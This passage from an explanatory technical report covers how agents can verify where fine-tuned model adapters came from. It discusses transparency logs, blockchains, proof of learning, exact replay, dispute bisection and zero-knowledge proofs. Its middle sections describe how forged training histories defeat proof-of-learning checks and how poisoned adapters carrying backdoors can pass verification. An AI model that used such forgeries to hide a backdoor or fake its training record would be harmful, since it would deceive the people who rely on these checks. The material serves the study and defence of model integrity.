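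The architecture became a Proposed Standard, the first formal stage for an internet standard, in June 2026. In late November, the IETF's page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* showed that the specification of how software communicates with a transparency service was with the editors for publication. One receipt format was due before the IETF's steering group on 17 December, and another was at an early stage. The page also listed 39 related documents, of which 15 mention agents in their titles and one proposes a log for releases of model weights. Most are individual drafts, like Sharif's. A can therefore already register an adapter in a standard way, but no standard specifies what the entry should contain.

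### One operator or many?

Witnesses can catch an operator that rewrites its log, but they can't make it accept an entry. If the company that runs the log also sells adapters, it could refuse to register A's, and witnesses wouldn't detect the refusal because a log without A's entry is still consistent. The operator could also go out of business.

A *blockchain* is an append-only ledger maintained by many computers, called nodes. The nodes follow a procedure for agreeing on each new batch of entries, so no single operator decides what goes in. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) identify availability and resistance to censorship as the distinctive advantages in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3). They note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though some other blockchains have had several, and acknowledge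 that many projects are decentralised in name only. A blockchain whose nodes all belong to one company does little to protect A from that company.

| | Log with one operator and witnesses | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries? | The operator | Many nodes, by agreement |
| Who can keep an entry out? | The operator | In principle nobody, if enough nodes are honest |
| What if an operator stops? | New entries stop, but old receipts still work | The other nodes carry on |
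| What if someone alters an old entry? | Witnesses and readers can detect it | Honest nodes reject it |
| Who can read the entries? | Whoever the operator allows | Everyone, unless the author hashes or encrypts them |
| Who stores them? | The operator and anyone who wants a copy | Many nodes |

The option in the last row takes a lot of storage for weights. At two bytes per number, A's adapter takes up about 17 MB. If 1,000 nodes each stored a copy, they would need 17 GB for one small adapter. If they stored only its hash, they would need 32 KB. Blockchain projects for AI mostly store only the hash. Allen and colleagues find that existing systems appear to keep much of the training data and many checkpoints (saved versions of a model) off the blockchain, often where users can't get at them. The blockchain then preserves only the hash, so if A deletes the adapter and nobody else has a copy,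 no one can examine it.

A and B can use an ordinary log without trusting each other, so distrust between them isn't in itself a reason to use a blockchain. With good witnesses, they don't have to trust the log's operator very much either. SCITT also lets A register the same statement with several services, in case one refuses. A blockchain makes more sense if every available operator has a reason to keep A out, or if a government could order them all to do so.

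It also makes more sense where detecting a conflict afterwards would be too late. If A pledges the same deposit to two buyers, the buyers need to know which pledge came first before either relies on the money. Two contradictory provenance records, however, can stay in the same log, and finding both is useful to B.

For agents that worry only about rewriting, a cheaper compromise is for the operator to put the log's root on a blockchain once a day. The 32-byte root covers every entry in the log at that point, so even an operator colluding with all its witnesses couldn't later change one of those entries without contradicting the published root. The operator would still decide which entries to accept. One of the drafts on the IETF's list proposes using Bitcoin for proofs of time.

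### The objection that a record isn't a proof

The fourth misconception listed in Allen and colleagues' survey is that recording a model's data and answers on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. They cite a widely referenced IBM blog post as an example. They are not hostile to blockchains; IC3 has industry funding, and one of the survey's two editors is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company.

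The survey's first objection is that recording provenance doesn't prove it. If A registers a false list of training documents, the ledger preserves it. Elsewhere, the survey illustrates the problem with a camera that signs its photographs. Someone could display an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photograph it. The signature and the ledger entry would both be genuine, but the record would still mislead anyone who took the picture for a real scene.

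Even an accurate list of the data doesn't determine how a model behaves, because the training procedure and the computers matter too. A could train on the same 20,000 invoices with steps ten times as large and get a useless adapter. Allen and colleagues add that training involves so much randomness that nobody can verify weights against a recorded process, "even in principle". That seems too strong as a general rule, since a developer can fix some sources of randomness and a verifier can replay part of a run and allow for small differences. Allen and colleagues also point out that there is no generally effective way to find backdoors, even with the weights.

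A record of a model's answers has the same weakness. An entry recording that model X gave answer Z to question Y doesn't prove that X produced Z, or that X should be believed.

These objections apply equally to a log with one operator, and they are hard to answer if a ledger entry is treated as evidence of quality. But people who build logs don't always claim that it is. Birkholz and colleagues state that the purpose of transparency is to hold issuers accountable, and that it doesn't prevent them from being dishonest. Allen and colleagues accept that publishing the hash of an open model gives users a fixed reference for checking that they have the authentic file.

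Defenders of ledgers point to narrower uses. A can't backdate a statement, because the log already has a signed root for the earlier date. If A quietly replaces the adapter on its website and keeps the version number, B's copy of the new file won't match the logged hash. A will also find it hard to deny making a statement that has been in the public log under its own key.

A genuine date on a prediction doesn't prove that A foresaw the result. A could register the hashes of forty different predictions about its adapter's accuracy and later reveal only the one that came true. B can guard against this by asking A to register the test and the planned number of attempts, in readable form, before running anything. One of the drafts on the IETF's list concerns registering evaluation criteria before a run. Advance registration would help less if A could register its other attempts under other names.

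A ledger can also help people find everyone who used a bad item, if users record what they load. NovaFabric logs agents' actions and links each action to the models, tools and files involved. A search for everything within five links of an item took under 46 milliseconds in 99% of cases on a graph of 10 million links, and about 168 milliseconds on 100 million, although the larger test had only 30 queries. If someone found a backdoor in A's adapter, a search like this could list the merged models and agents that depend on it.

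The list would be only as complete as the records. In its own evaluation, NovaFabric captured every expected model call and tool call, but only about 65% of all the evidence the test scenarios required. Companies may also not want to publish which adapters they use.

### A dispute about A's adapter

Suppose A registered its record on 1 September, with the hashes of the adapter, base model and training data, and the claim of 62% accuracy. B loaded the adapter two days later and kept the receipt. On 1 October B finds that it has paid an invoice into the wrong account, because the model altered the account number.

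A might reply that B tampered with the file. B can disprove this without the log by showing that its copy matches the hash A signed. The signed hash also protects A, because if B planted a fault in its copy to blame A, the copy would no longer match.

The log matters more when A's answer depends on a date. If A produces a warning dated 5 September against using the adapter for payments, B can ask for its receipt. A receipt from 2 October would show that A registered the warning only after the complaint. If A says that someone stole its key on 20 September, the theft can't explain the entry, which was logged 19 days earlier. If A says the theft happened in August, it could explain the entry, but A then has to explain why it didn't object for a month while a public log listed an adapter it hadn't released under its name, though it may not have been checking the log.

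The entry doesn't show that B was running this adapter when the payment went wrong, so B needs reliable logs of its own. It also doesn't show whether A planted the fault or unknowingly bought poisoned data. The month doesn't count as a month of testing either, since anyone who had access to the adapter may not have tried it in that time. To find out whether the adapter causes the fault, someone has to run it on similar invoices, which requires a copy of the file as well as its hash.

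If the fault reappears, B can register its own signed warning about the adapter. SCITT allows several issuers to make conflicting statements about one item, so A's record and B's warning would both remain in the log. C would find both when it checked the log before loading the adapter, and would have to decide whether to believe B, which may be one of A's competitors.

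## Can re-running parts of a training run show that it took place?

A can sign and register a detailed record of its training without having done any of the training. B could test the record by training the adapter again, from the same base model and invoices, and comparing the result with A's file. But this would take as much computation as the original run, and the two files would probably differ even if A had been honest. Researchers have therefore tried checking only small parts of a run, and more recently have found ways to make a repeated run produce exactly the same result.

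### Keeping a log

Training is a long series of small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates the *gradient*, which shows how the model's error on the batch would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If A used batches of 20 invoices, one pass over its 20,000 invoices took 1,000 steps, and its three passes took 3,000.

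The result of a step depends only on the weights before it, the batch, and settings such as the size of the step. B can therefore check a step from the middle of the run without repeating the earlier ones, as long as A saved the weights at that point. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, built a protocol on this. A keeps a log with four kinds of entry:

- Checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals, such as every ten steps.
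- The position in the training set of every example in every batch, in the order A used them.
- Hashes of those examples, which stop A from substituting others later.
- The settings, including the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights).

A encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp or in a public ledger. Otherwise, someone could copy the log and claim to have trained the adapter first.

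With a checkpoint every ten steps, A's log divides the run into 300 stretches. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps two extra numbers for each weight, and B needs these to repeat a step. At four bytes per number, each checkpoint of the adapter takes about 100 MB and the whole log about 30 GB. For a full model of 8 billion weights, the same 300 checkpoints would take almost 29 TB. Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per pass, which many developers save anyway, could be enough, but their runs had 200 passes. In a run of three passes, B would have only three long stretches to choose from.

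### Replaying part of the run

B checks the log as follows:

1. B verifies A's signature and decrypts the log.
2. B checks the weights that the run started from.
3. B picks some stretches to replay. A hands over the invoices used in them, and B compares their hashes with those in the log.
4. For each stretch, B loads the checkpoint at the beginning and trains for ten steps with the same invoices and settings.
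5. B measures the distance between its own weights and A's next checkpoint. If the distance is above a set threshold, B rejects the log.

Without the second step, a thief could take someone else's finished adapter, train it a little further, log only the extra training, and claim that the run started from random numbers that happened to work very well. Jia and colleagues therefore require a proof for any existing model that a run starts from, and so on back to a model that started from random weights. This is easier for B, which already has the base model and only needs to compare hashes. B can also test statistically whether the adapter's starting numbers come from the random distribution that A named. In experiments on two image classifiers, one model failed this test after an average of seven training steps and the other after one, so it is hard to pass off ordinary trained weights as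 untrained ones.

For the third step, Jia and colleagues have the verifier replay the stretches of each pass where the weights moved furthest. Updates in honest training tend to be small, and someone who joins an invented history to real weights may need a large jump somewhere. But A can work out from its own log which stretches B will replay.

### Why the numbers differ

The fifth step needs a threshold because B's weights won't match A's exactly. A computer keeps only so many digits of each number and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 1.

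GPUs, the chips that do most training, split long sums among many small processors. Different GPUs split them differently, and Allen and colleagues note that even a single GPU can give slightly different results when it repeats a calculation. Each training step then starts from slightly different weights, and the differences grow.

Jia and colleagues measured how fast replay errors grow, using a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. When they replayed single steps, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and batches, it was about 96% of that distance.

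They also tried PyTorch's deterministic mode, which removes some of the randomness. The error over the whole run fell to about 57% of the yardstick, but training became much slower and accuracy dropped by more than a percentage point. The error didn't fall on a larger classifier.

B therefore has to replay short stretches and set the threshold above the error that hardware alone produces but well below the distance between unrelated models. The right threshold depends on the model, the data, the hardware and the length of the stretches, so B would need to do some trial runs. Even a small distance between two models' weights doesn't guarantee that they behave similarly, according to research cited by Allen and colleagues.

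### The odds of catching a forgery

Suppose A forged a share *f* of the stretches, perhaps by training on invoices other than those in the log. After A publishes the log, B replays *k* stretches chosen at random. Each pick misses the forged ones with probability 1 − *f*, so B's chance of catching A is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If *f* is 5% and *k* is 60, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. (With 15 forged stretches out of 300 and no repeated picks, it is slightly better, at about 97%.)

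In A's short run, 60 stretches are a fifth of the training. B wouldn't need more stretches for a longer run. If a run had a million steps, 60 stretches of ten steps would be only 0.06% of it.

Small forgeries are harder to catch. If A forged 1% of a long run, B would catch it only 45% of the time with 60 replays, and would need 299 to catch it 95% of the time. If A forged a single stretch out of 300, B would catch it 20% of the time with 60 replays.

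The formula also assumes that a forged stretch always fails when B replays it. If it fails only with probability *p*, B's chance of catching A drops to 1 − (1 − *pf*)ᵏ. With *p* at 10% and the other numbers as before, the chance is 26% instead of 95%. If A can build stretches that always pass, *p* is zero, and B will never catch A however many stretches it replays.

### Forged logs that pass

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that such stretches are possible. They started from the finished weights of models that someone else had trained and forged training logs for them.

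Each fake checkpoint was within the threshold distance of the next. Zhang and colleagues then altered the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, so that training on them hardly changed the weights. When a verifier replayed a stretch of training, the resulting weights were therefore still within the threshold of the next fake checkpoint, and every replay passed even though the whole history was false. The starting weights also passed the statistical test, because the result depends only on which values occur, not on how they are arranged.

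Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient calculations for each fake step and one for each honest step, but a forger needs far fewer steps. For one image classifier, about 1,000 fake steps were enough. That is 31,000 gradient calculations, about 40% of the 78,000 used in honest training. A faster version of the attack took less time than honest training with anywhere from 1,000 to 6,000 fake steps. An earlier idea was to train normally for a while and then forge one large step to the finished weights. This didn't work, as the replay error was still eight times too large after about as much computing as an honest run.

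The attack works only if the verifier doesn't know the true training data, since a verifier with the original images would notice the changes. If B had supplied the invoices and kept their hashes, A couldn't alter them without B noticing. But A chose the invoices, and B has never seen them.

All these experiments used image classifiers. The attack may be harder against a language model, because a forger can't change a word in an invoice slightly, the way they can change the brightness of a pixel. B would be unwise to rely on this without tests.

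B also needs protection against forgeries that the protocol wasn't designed to prevent. Jia and colleagues wanted to stop thieves from claiming other people's models with little effort, so they count a forgery as a success only if it takes fewer resources than honest training. If A trained its adapter on poisoned invoices and wants a clean-looking history for it, A may be willing to use more resources than training would take. That forgery would deceive B, but the protocol would still be secure by its own definition.

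### What the inventors concluded

All seven inventors of proof of learning and one other person wrote the next major critique, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They agreed that the protocol was insecure but thought Zhang and colleagues had attacked a weak version of it. In the attack on one of the classifiers, the stretches were 100 steps long and the threshold was 10% of the distance between unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues cut both to about a tenth of those values, the attack stopped working. They argued that the verifier should set both.

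They then found attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation of the earlier ones. One kind exploits the fixed threshold. The noise in honest training varies during a run, so a threshold loose enough for the noisiest steps can let forged steps pass elsewhere. Another kind exploits the rule that the verifier replays the stretches with the largest changes. The forger makes those stretches valid and cheats in the ones the verifier will skip. Choosing stretches at random would prevent the second kind of attack but not the first.

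Fang and colleagues suggested making the threshold proportional to the size of the change. Suppose A's log shows the weights moving by 0.05, but in B's replay they move by only 0.001. The two results differ by between 0.049 and 0.051, which is within a fixed threshold of 0.1, so the forgery passes. If B requires the difference to be no larger than the smaller of the two movements, the limit is 0.001 and the forgery fails. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but nobody has proved that it would stop future attacks.

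They concluded that a provably secure version isn't possible until researchers understand training better. A verifier would need a good model of the noise in honest training to set the tightest workable threshold. It would also need to know whether having the finished weights makes it easier to construct a valid history, which is an open mathematical question. They had no practical attack based on that question.

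Fang and colleagues considered commitments promising, and a ledger would help somewhat. If A had to register a hash of its data before training and a hash of each checkpoint during training, someone who later stole the finished adapter couldn't backdate a history. But A could secretly train a poisoned adapter, prepare a false history for it, and then register the fake checkpoints one by one over the following week as if training were under way.

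### Looking for traces of the data

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed *proof of training data*, which relies on models partly memorising the data they have just seen. As *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the trainer shares its checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether each one has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on.

If A's log lists certain invoices just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do unusually well on them. If it doesn't, A probably trained on something else. This test could catch A if it listed clean invoices but trained on a different set. It is less suited to finding a few poisoned invoices that A left out of the log, because B can't test the model on documents it doesn't have.

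Arun and colleagues group this method with proof of learning. They consider both narrow and without rigorous guarantees, and perhaps suitable only for low-value tasks. They were presenting a competing system, and some of them work at the company Gensyn, but the inventors of proof of learning share their view of it.

### Making a repeat exact

Allen and colleagues' survey includes the objection that training is too random for anyone to check weights against a recorded process. This is reasonable for an adapter that A trained last month in the ordinary way, but A could set up a run for checking from the start. It could take the order of the batches and other random choices from a published seed, a number that makes a random-number generator produce the same sequence every time. Rounding is harder to control, but the survey describes several methods for doing so.

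One method, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), does each calculation with extra digits and then rounds. Where two machines might round differently, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way. According to Arun and colleagues, training the language model GPT-2 with this method takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. It also produces 18 MB of rounding records per step for a version with 1.5 billion weights, which would be 18 TB over a million steps. They add that the method's security depends on the errors staying within the extra digits, which isn't guaranteed.

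Arun and colleagues' own software, RepOps, fixes the order of the additions instead. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each number in the resulting matrix is a sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU compute different numbers at the same time and in any order, but it always adds the products for each number in the same order. Machines that follow the same arithmetic standard then get identical results, down to the last bit.

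The GPU has less freedom to divide up the work, so it runs more slowly. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary PyTorch:

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training a Llama model (1 billion weights) | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Training a Llama model (1 billion weights) | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Fine-tuning a Llama model with LoRA (8 billion weights) | A100, 80 GB | 126% |
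| Running a Llama model (8 billion weights) | A100, 80 GB | 98% |

These figures probably understate the overhead in practice. Both sides of the comparison used 32-bit numbers, the only kind RepOps supported, while developers often train with 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. RepOps also worked only on a single GPU, which rules out large models that need many. It should still be able to handle A's adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, because the LoRA test used a slightly larger model. Exact replay therefore seems more practical for the adapters that agents exchange than for the base models.

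Exact replay has no error threshold for a forger to exploit. Two honest runs of the same program give the same hash, so if the hashes differ, someone didn't follow the program. But a matching hash doesn't show that the data was harmless, because B's replay would also reproduce a backdoor from poisoned invoices.

### Settling a dispute between two providers

Exact replay also allows a check that takes the verifier less computation. Suppose B wants to train an adapter but has no suitable GPUs, so it pays two providers, P and Q, to run the same program. If their results have the same hash, B accepts the result. If the hashes differ, B has to find out who is wrong without repeating the run.

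In 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published *refereed delegation*, a solution for ordinary programs. P and Q started from the same weights and ended with different ones, so there must be a step where they agree on the weights before it but not after it. B finds such a step by *bisection*, repeatedly halving the disputed part of the run.

Take a run of a million steps in which P cheated at step 618,034. B asks both providers for the hash of their weights halfway through the disputed part and compares the answers:

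| Round | Checkpoint compared | Hashes | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Match | 500,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Differ | 250,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Differ | 125,000 |
| 4 | 562,500 | Match | 62,500 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | | | 1 |

Because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 rounds are enough for a million steps. B receives two 32-byte hashes in each round, or 1,280 bytes in total. For the 3,000 steps in A's run, 12 rounds would be enough.

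For a large model, even one training step may be too much for B. Arun and colleagues' system, Verde, therefore divides the step into its individual operations, such as matrix multiplications, and finds the first one where P and Q differ. Each provider has already committed to a hash of the operation's description, inputs and outputs. There are three possibilities:

- P and Q performed different operations. B looks up which one the program calls for.
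- They used different inputs. B checks which input matches the weights or the earlier result that both had already accepted.
- They agree on the operation and the inputs but report different outputs. B performs this one operation itself.

Arun and colleagues estimate that checking a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. B would need dozens of megabytes of memory to check the largest operations in most language models.

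To find the disputed step in Verde, each provider saves perhaps 100 checkpoints and sends all their hashes at once. The providers then repeat only the stretch where the hashes first differ, saving 100 checkpoints within it. Since 100³ is a million, three rounds find the step in a million-step run, and each provider repeats only about 1% of its run. Verde avoids strict bisection because the providers would need a hash for any step that B might ask about. Hashing the weights and optimiser data of an 8-billion-weight model takes about 15 seconds, so doing it after each of a million steps would take 174 days. For the same model, 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes. Saving 20 per round reduces this to a few hundred gigabytes, but the providers then repeat about 5% of the run.

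### One honest provider

Verde guarantees B the right result if at least one provider is honest, even if there are ten providers and the other nine lie. A majority vote among ten would need at least six honest providers. If all ten are dishonest and their results differ, Verde exposes nine of them, but B accepts the last one's wrong result. If all ten return the same wrong result, there is no dispute and B accepts it.

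B therefore has to choose providers that are unlikely to collude, and Sybil identities make this difficult. If A secretly controls both P and Q, their matching hashes prove nothing. Choosing providers with different owners may not be enough either. Arun and colleagues warn about providers that share a data centre, since one fault or break-in there could affect them all.

B also pays for the work twice. For the LoRA run in Arun and colleagues' tests, each provider would need 2.26 times the ordinary computing time, so two providers would need about 4.5 times as much as a single unchecked run. The added expense may be acceptable for a small adapter, but few companies would pay it for a large model.

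### Accepting a result unless someone objects

Hiring a second provider for every run is wasteful if most providers are honest, so *optimistic* schemes accept a result unless someone challenges it within a set period. A would publish its adapter along with the program, the data and a deposit. Anyone could repeat the run, and if they got a different hash, a referee would settle the dispute by bisection and the loser would forfeit money. This works only if at least one honest party checks, and deposits may not give anyone enough reason to do so.

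The referee can be a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain. Arbitrum and Optimism, which process transactions outside a main blockchain, already settle disputes this way, but according to Allen and colleagues, the method these systems use has so far not been applicable to machine learning. The systems keep the computer's memory in a Merkle tree so that they can prove what changed at each instruction. Each write to memory requires updating the hashes up to the root, about 30 of them for a memory with a billion entries. Training writes to memory far too often for this.

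Verde avoids the problem by treating each training step as a fixed set of large operations, but its referee may have to multiply matrices, which is too much computation for a smart contract. Ethereum, a leading blockchain for smart contracts, also has no built-in support for the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use. Allen and colleagues describe other designs in their August 2026 survey. Arbigraph can handle programs whose next operation depends on the data, which fixed sets of operations can't. TAO lets each provider use its GPU in the normal way and accepts small differences in the results, within limits set separately for each operation. Any tolerance gives a forger some room to cheat, as it did in proof of learning, but the rounding error of a single operation is much easier to predict than the drift over a hundred training steps.

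TAO is designed for checking a model's answers. Training takes orders of magnitude more computing and data, and the survey leaves open which optimistic method, if any, would suit it. For now, A could more realistically train with reproducible software and let B, or a provider that B trusts, repeat the run. A would have to plan this before training, because B can't repeat a run exactly unless A controlled the rounding during the original run.

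A would also have to show someone its data. Repeating the whole run requires all 20,000 invoices. Spot checks reveal fewer, but if B replays a random fifth of the stretches in a run of three passes, it will still see about 49% of the invoices (1 − 0.8³). If the invoices belong to A's customers, A may have no right to share them. A zero-knowledge proof could keep them private, but it would take much more computation.

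## Can a cryptographic proof show that training or testing was done correctly, and at what cost?

Replaying A's training requires someone to see its invoices. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, A can instead give B a file that shows a stated computation has a certain result, without revealing anything else about A's private inputs, such as its weights or invoices. B doesn't have to repeat the computation or trust a chip maker. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reviewed this approach, measured six proof programs in November 2026, and found that producing a proof is by far the most demanding step.

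Allen and colleagues note that people who work on blockchains often call any short proof of a computation "ZK", even if it hides nothing. So A should check that its software hides the invoices.

### From a neural network to a set of sums

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but weights are decimals, so A quantises the model by multiplying every number by a fixed scale and rounding. With a scale of 16,384, the weight 0.137 becomes 2,245. All further arithmetic wraps round to zero at a very large prime number (77 digits long in several of these systems), as the hours on a clock do at 12.

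The quantised model differs slightly from the original. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) compared adapters trained in quantised arithmetic with ordinary ones. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 2.2% higher with the quantised adapters at rank 8 and 2.9% higher at rank 16. This loss is small, but so is A's claimed gain of ten invoices in 500, so B should check that the claim and the proof refer to the same version.

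A then commits to the quantised weights. An ordinary hash would also fix them, but proving anything about the hashed weights without revealing them would be awkward. Proof systems use commitments that A can *open* at a chosen point, which means proving the value of one particular combination of the weights and nothing else.

Most of the remaining computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which A can prove correct with a protocol called *sumcheck*. For the other functions, A uses *lookups* in a public table.

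### A sumcheck by hand

Every number in a matrix product is a sum of products. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1, 3, 5 and the weights are 1, 3, 2, 4. A claims that

2×1 + 1×3 + 3×2 + 5×4 = 31.

Sumcheck, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets B check this by halving the lists until each has one number left.

**Round 1.** A splits the inputs into (2, 1) and (3, 5), and the weights into (1, 3) and (2, 4). It then writes a formula that gives the first half of each list at X = 0 and the second half at X = 1. The inputs become 2 + X and 1 + 4X, and the weights become 1 + X and 3 + X. The sum of their products is

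g(X) = (2 + X)(1 + X) + (1 + 4X)(3 + X) = 5 + 16X + 5X².

A sends B the coefficients of g, which are 5, 16 and 5. B checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 26 = 31. B then picks a random number, say 3, and computes g(3) = 98. At X = 3 the inputs are 5 and 13 and the weights are 4 and 6, so A must now show that 5×4 + 13×6 = 98.

**Round 2.** A does the same with the shorter lists:

h(Y) = (5 + 8Y)(4 + 2Y) = 20 + 42Y + 16Y².

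B checks that h(0) + h(1) = 20 + 78 = 98, then picks another random number, say 2, and gets h(2) = 168. One input (21) and one weight (8) remain, and 21 × 8 is also 168.

B still needs to know that 21 and 8 are correct. A opens its commitment to prove that the committed weights give 8 when combined using B's choices, 3 and 2. B can compute 21 itself if it knows the inputs, but if they came from an earlier layer of the network, A has to prove 21 with another sumcheck on that layer.

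Now suppose A claims that the sum is 32. It has to send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 32, such as 5 + 17X + 5X². When B picks 3, this formula gives 101 instead of 98, so A has to defend a false claim about the shorter lists. A can pass the second round's sum check with 20 + 45Y + 16Y², but when B picks 2, this formula gives 174, and B rejects the proof because 21 × 8 is 168.

A can avoid detection only if B picks a number at which the false formula agrees with the true one. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two points, and B picks from a range of 77-digit numbers after A has sent its formula.

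With only four products, adding them up directly would have been less work for B. The sumcheck is more useful when a model multiplies, for example, a 512 by 4,096 matrix of inputs by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, which takes 8.6 billion multiplications. B can use random numbers to merge the rows and columns, so that a single sumcheck of 12 rounds checks the whole product. A sends three numbers per round, or about 1.2 KB in total, plus the openings.

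A can also do all this without B present. It gets each "random" number by hashing everything it has written so far, and it can't control the hash's output. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

To prove a whole model's computation, A works backwards from the output. Each sumcheck leaves one claim about a layer's weights, which A proves by opening the commitment, and one claim about the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. The last claim is about the model's input text.

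### Looking up everything else

Neural networks also use functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Writing ReLU as sums and products takes a lot of computation. It takes less to publish a table that pairs every permitted input with its output, and have A prove that it used only pairs from the table.

Take a table with the pairs (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and suppose A used (2, 2) twice and (−1, 0) once. A turns each pair into a single number by adding the input to *r* times the output, where *r* is random. Call the results *a* for (2, 2) and *b* for (−1, 0). For another random number β, A then proves that

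1/(β + *a*) + 1/(β + *b*) + 1/(β + *a*) = 2/(β + *a*) + 1/(β + *b*).

The left side has a term for every pair A used, and the right side has a term for every row of the table, multiplied by the number of times A says it used that row. If A had used the false pair (−1, 2), the left side would contain a term with no match on the right, and the two sides would almost certainly differ. Both sides are sums, so A can prove them with sumcheck.

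*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, took 56–64% of the proving time in four language models.

### Three statements that people confuse

A could offer B a valid proof of any of these statements:

| Statement | For A's adapter | What B still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| This output came from these weights | The base model with the adapter produced this reading of this invoice | Whether the reading is right, and how A got the weights |
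| These weights came from this training on this data | Three passes over the 20,000 committed invoices turn the base model into this adapted model | Whether the adapter is any good |
| These weights reach this score on this test | The adapter gets 310 of these 500 invoices right | How A trained it, and how it does on other invoices |

A proof about an output is useful when agent A runs the model and agent B only receives answers, since A might otherwise switch to a model that takes less compute. If B has the adapter, it can produce the output itself, so it doesn't need the proof.

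Signed provenance records can list a dataset without showing that A trained on it. A proof about training would fill this gap. In Akgül and colleagues' version, A publishes a hash of the starting weights, a description of the training program and a commitment to the data. A then proves that some sequence of batches, drawn from the committed data by the stated rule, leads step by step from the starting weights to the final ones. The batches stay secret.

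Rounding makes this statement slightly imprecise. Akgül and colleagues accept a step if each updated number is within a tolerance of the exact result, and one part of that tolerance is 0.003 by default. The Adam optimiser usually moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, often around 0.0001 for LoRA. If the tolerance applies directly to the weights, as their description suggests, a forger could move each weight about thirty times as far as an honest step does. B would want a much tighter limit.

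A proof about a score helps if A requires payment before handing over the adapter. Once B has the file, it can run its own test.

### Why proving is slow and checking is faster

AI chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, so the chip has to build each multiplication from several smaller ones. The tensor cores that give GPUs most of their speed for AI did not speed up proof programs until very recently.

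A proof also has to account for every intermediate value, whereas an ordinary run can discard most of them. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one LoRA training step on a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, which fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time. A then has to commit to much of this data. With one type of commitment, committing to 268 million numbers and proving a value from them took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

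B does much less work than A. If a sum has a million terms, A has to work through all of them, while B checks 20 short formulas and an opening. Doubling the number of terms doubles A's work but adds only one round for B.

Checking a proof can still take most of a minute. Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA, a program that proves LoRA training steps were done correctly, on a 7-billion-weight model with 2,048 *tokens* (words or parts of words). Proving a step took 253 seconds and checking the proof took 40.

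### What the proofs cost

These figures are the developers' own, as reported in Xia and colleagues' review. The systems use different settings and security levels, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Year | What it proves | Weights in the model | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | One pass through the model | 13 billion | One A100, 40 GB | 803 s for 2,048 tokens |
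| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | 2025 | One LoRA training step | Not reported | Two to four 80 GB GPUs | 16.8–31.2 s |
| VeriLoRA | 2026 | One LoRA training step | 3–13 billion | One A100, 80 GB | 122–249 s |
| zkLLMPoT | 2026 | A score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | One A100, 40 GB | 41–59 s, main operations only |
| zkLLMPoT | 2026 | A score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | One A100, 40 GB | 131 s, main operations only |

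zkLLM's 803 seconds are a little over 13 minutes for a single pass. When Xia and colleagues ran a revised public version on one layer of a 7-billion-weight model, it took 47.8 seconds. At that rate, the model's 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, almost twice as long as the developers reported for a larger model. The code and hardware weren't the same, so this doesn't refute the original figure, but users probably shouldn't expect to match it.

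Newer systems may be much faster. The company Attestable says it can prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100, a newer GPU. That would be about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, for a model more than twice the size. The claim comes from the company's blog, and Xia and colleagues note it hasn't had peer review.

Proofs of training have also improved quickly. In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about 1,000 weights. In 2024, the Kaizen system took 882 seconds to prove each training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, according to Liang and colleagues. VeriLoRA takes less time per step for models up to 1,300 times as large, although its task is easier in one respect because training changes only the adapter, not the base model.

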